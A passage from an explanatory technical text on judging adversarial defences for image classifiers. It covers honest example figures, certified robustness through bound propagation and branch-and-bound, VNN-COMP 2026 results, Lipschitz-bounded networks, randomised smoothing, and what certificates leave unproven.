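An unusual image can also help an evaluator choose the next experiment. When a gradient-free attack breaks images that the gradient-based attack missed, Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at what those images have in common. If the gradient-based attack misses only very bright photographs, for example, the evaluator might check how the defence treats values near 255. An image can be useful for this even if the authors chose which one to show, as long as they say why.

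### A fairer display

A figure with a few images can't replace a success rate, but it can at least give an honest impression of one. For a CIFAR-10 defence, the authors could follow these steps:

1. Draw ten test images at random before running any attack, and publish the random seed.
2. Attack each image towards all nine wrong classes, with the strongest attack from the full evaluation.
3. Show the outcomes as a grid of ten rows and nine columns, with different colours for the true class, the target class and any third class.
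4. Print the picture with the highest target score from each row, whether or not the attack succeeded.
5. For a randomised defence, give the number of fresh runs on which each printed picture got the target class.
6. State the success rate on the full test set beside the figure.

Using every wrong class as a target is manageable when there are nine, but not when there are 999, as on ImageNet. An ImageNet paper could instead use the few highest-ranked wrong classes and a random sample of the others, and list the chosen classes in the caption.

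If a defence fails on 1% of images, about 90% of figures showing ten randomly chosen images will contain no failures. If the full evaluation found failures, the figure should include a second row of them, labelled as selected.

They should also release the attacked images in a format that preserves every pixel value, together with the clean originals and the exact model. Carlini and colleagues ask for a one-line script that runs the complete defence on a single image. Such a script can save a lot of time. They report that in the re-test of nine conference defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. Critics can also share material with developers. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing and offered them code or adversarial images. All but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

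### Proving that one image is safe

A certificate removes the uncertainty about the attack. For an image x with true class y and one target class t, the certifier looks for a lower bound on the gap between the two logits:

minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_t(x + δ) ]

If the bound is above zero, the true class always beats the target, so no attack within the budget can produce the target label, though another wrong class might still win. To prove that the label can't change, the certifier needs a positive bound for every wrong class, as *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains. Suppose the lower bounds for a cat picture are 1.1 against "ship" and −0.2 against "dog". No attack within the budget can get the picture labelled "ship", but these bounds don't rule out "dog".

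The undefended four-pixel classifier is easy to certify. Its gap (the target's logit minus the true class's) starts at −0.4. The absolute values of its weights add up to 10, so a budget of 0.03 can raise the gap by at most 0.3, to −0.1. The gap stays negative, so no attack within that budget can succeed on this image.

The same argument doesn't work with rounding to the nearest 0.05, because the gap can then reach +0.1. The certifier can't prove the image safe, and in this case an attack does exist. At any budget below 0.025, however, rounding returns every pixel to 0.5 and the gap stays at −0.4, which proves the image safe at that budget.

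### Proofs for real networks

Calculating the minimum exactly is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, so in practice the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore start with a bound that is faster to compute and tighten it if necessary.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds for each number in the network, layer by layer. These bounds can be too wide because the method ignores that different numbers depend on the same pixel. Suppose the four-pixel network calculates 3a in two parts, as 5a − 2a. At a budget of 0.03, interval propagation treats a as 0.53 in one part and 0.47 in the other, although it can't be both. The total size of the weights becomes 14 instead of 10, the gap appears to reach +0.02, and the proof fails for an image that is safe.

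One common remedy, linear bound propagation, keeps each bound as a formula in the original pixels, so 5a − 2a becomes 3a again and the bound returns to −0.1. Another, branch-and-bound, splits the problem into cases. If the verifier considers a from 0.47 to 0.50 and from 0.50 to 0.53 separately, even the simple interval method gives upper bounds of −0.13 and −0.04. Both are negative, so the image is safe.

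*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest current tools combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. Eleven teams entered, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won, and Vibecheck came a close second. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they wrote it with an AI coding assistant.

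One benchmark in the 2026 competition came from networks trained to be easy to verify. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column counts both certified images and timeouts as robust, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified | Timed out | At most |
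|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 2/255, the verifier certified more images for the standard network, but it ran out of time on so many of the wide network's images that the wide network might be more robust. At 8/255, the ranges are narrow, so the results are close to final. No attack within this budget can push the standard network's accuracy below 35.49% on these images. The leading empirical defence keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, but a better attack could lower that figure.

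Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. α,β-CROWN had one verdict that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, compared with 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an unfinished newcomer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports an attack has to supply the attacked input, and the judges run it through the network, so a single image can overturn a false proof. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof may go unnoticed, so some benchmarks contain planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

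Rounding can also make a certificate less reliable, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic while the network itself runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very close to a class boundary may get different labels depending on how the computation is done. A certificate with a tiny margin therefore deserves less trust than one with a large margin.

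### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Some networks are designed so that certification takes little computation. If K is the most a score gap can change per unit of l2 distance (its Lipschitz constant), then no perturbation shorter than the gap divided by K can close it. For the undefended four-pixel classifier, K is √30, about 5.48, so the safe distance is 0.4 / 5.48 = 0.073. Because the classifier is linear, this is also the length of the smallest successful l2 change. With more than two classes, the safe distance is the smallest of the distances calculated for each wrong class.

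Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but K is often so large that the certificate is useless. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. Its largest ImageNet model, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% of images at an l2 budget of 36/255, with 57.0% clean accuracy. A second model, trained for a budget of 1.0, certified 22.4%, with 41.0% clean accuracy.

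Hu and colleagues report gains of 3 and 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this type. The 8-point gain is clear, but the 3-point gain depends on which earlier network is used for comparison. One had already certified 40.7% at 36/255, though it was trained with additional generated images and the new model was not.

### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing can certify much larger networks because it treats them as black boxes. It adds random noise of size σ to many copies of the image and counts the labels. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the most common label, the smoothed answer is safe within an l2 distance of

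R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

That formula treats all the other labels as a single rival. A certificate against one target can reach further, using

R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_t) )

Suppose the classifier labels at least 70% of a picture's noisy copies "cat" and at most 1% "ship". The picture is then certified against "ship" for perturbations up to size 0.71, but against all wrong labels only up to 0.26.

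The certifier can't test every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. If all n copies get the same label, the sample shows only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the largest possible R is about 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.6 for 10,000 and 1.9 for 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019.

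A smoothing classifier from 2019 certified 37% of ImageNet images at an l2 budget of 1.0, with 57% clean accuracy. Both figures are well above those of the 2026 LipNeXt model at the same budget, although LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error and don't need thousands of noisy copies of each image.

Recent work tries to make smoothing more accurate or cheaper:

- *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the amount of noise separately for each image, since low noise suits small budgets and high noise suits large ones.
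- *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies before classification. It retrains the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's mistakes, which raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at a distance of 1.25.
- *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and certifies images nearly ten times faster. The calculation treats the network as linear near the image, so an evaluator should check how the method accounts for the error in that approximation.

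The deployed system may be weaker than the certified one. To save time, it might classify only 100 noisy copies of an image and give no answer if the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay within the certified distance and still make the vote so close that the system often gives no answer. Their ImageNet system gave no answer on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, and on 1% with 10,000.

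### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that the predicted label stays the same within a given perturbation budget, which is useful only if the label is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would be certified on every cat picture at any budget, and a figure showing one of those pictures would contain a valid proof. The classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%, because one in ten test images is a cat.

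Test images come with their true classes, so an evaluator can check this. A system in use can't, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Position*. An attacked image can also have a certificate. After the four-pixel attack with a budget of 0.05, the gap is +0.1, so no further change below 0.01 per pixel can undo the attack. A certifier given only this image would correctly report that the target label is stable. Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. That warning is fair for anyone who uses certificates to detect attacks, but it doesn't weaken certified accuracy as a measurement on labelled test images.

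Certificates also depend on the distance measure and the exact network. A proof for small pixel changes doesn't normally cover a rotated image. Retraining the network voids the old proofs, and the new ones may be quite different. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports very large differences in certified robustness between networks trained with different random seeds.

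The main limitation of a certificate is that it covers only the image it was computed for. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where a proof can cover the whole system. Developers can still choose which certified images to show in a figure, but a random sample supports a broader claim. If 100 randomly drawn images all get correct certificates, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 97% of similar images would too. The calculation is the same as for 100 failed attacks, but this result holds against every attack within the budget.
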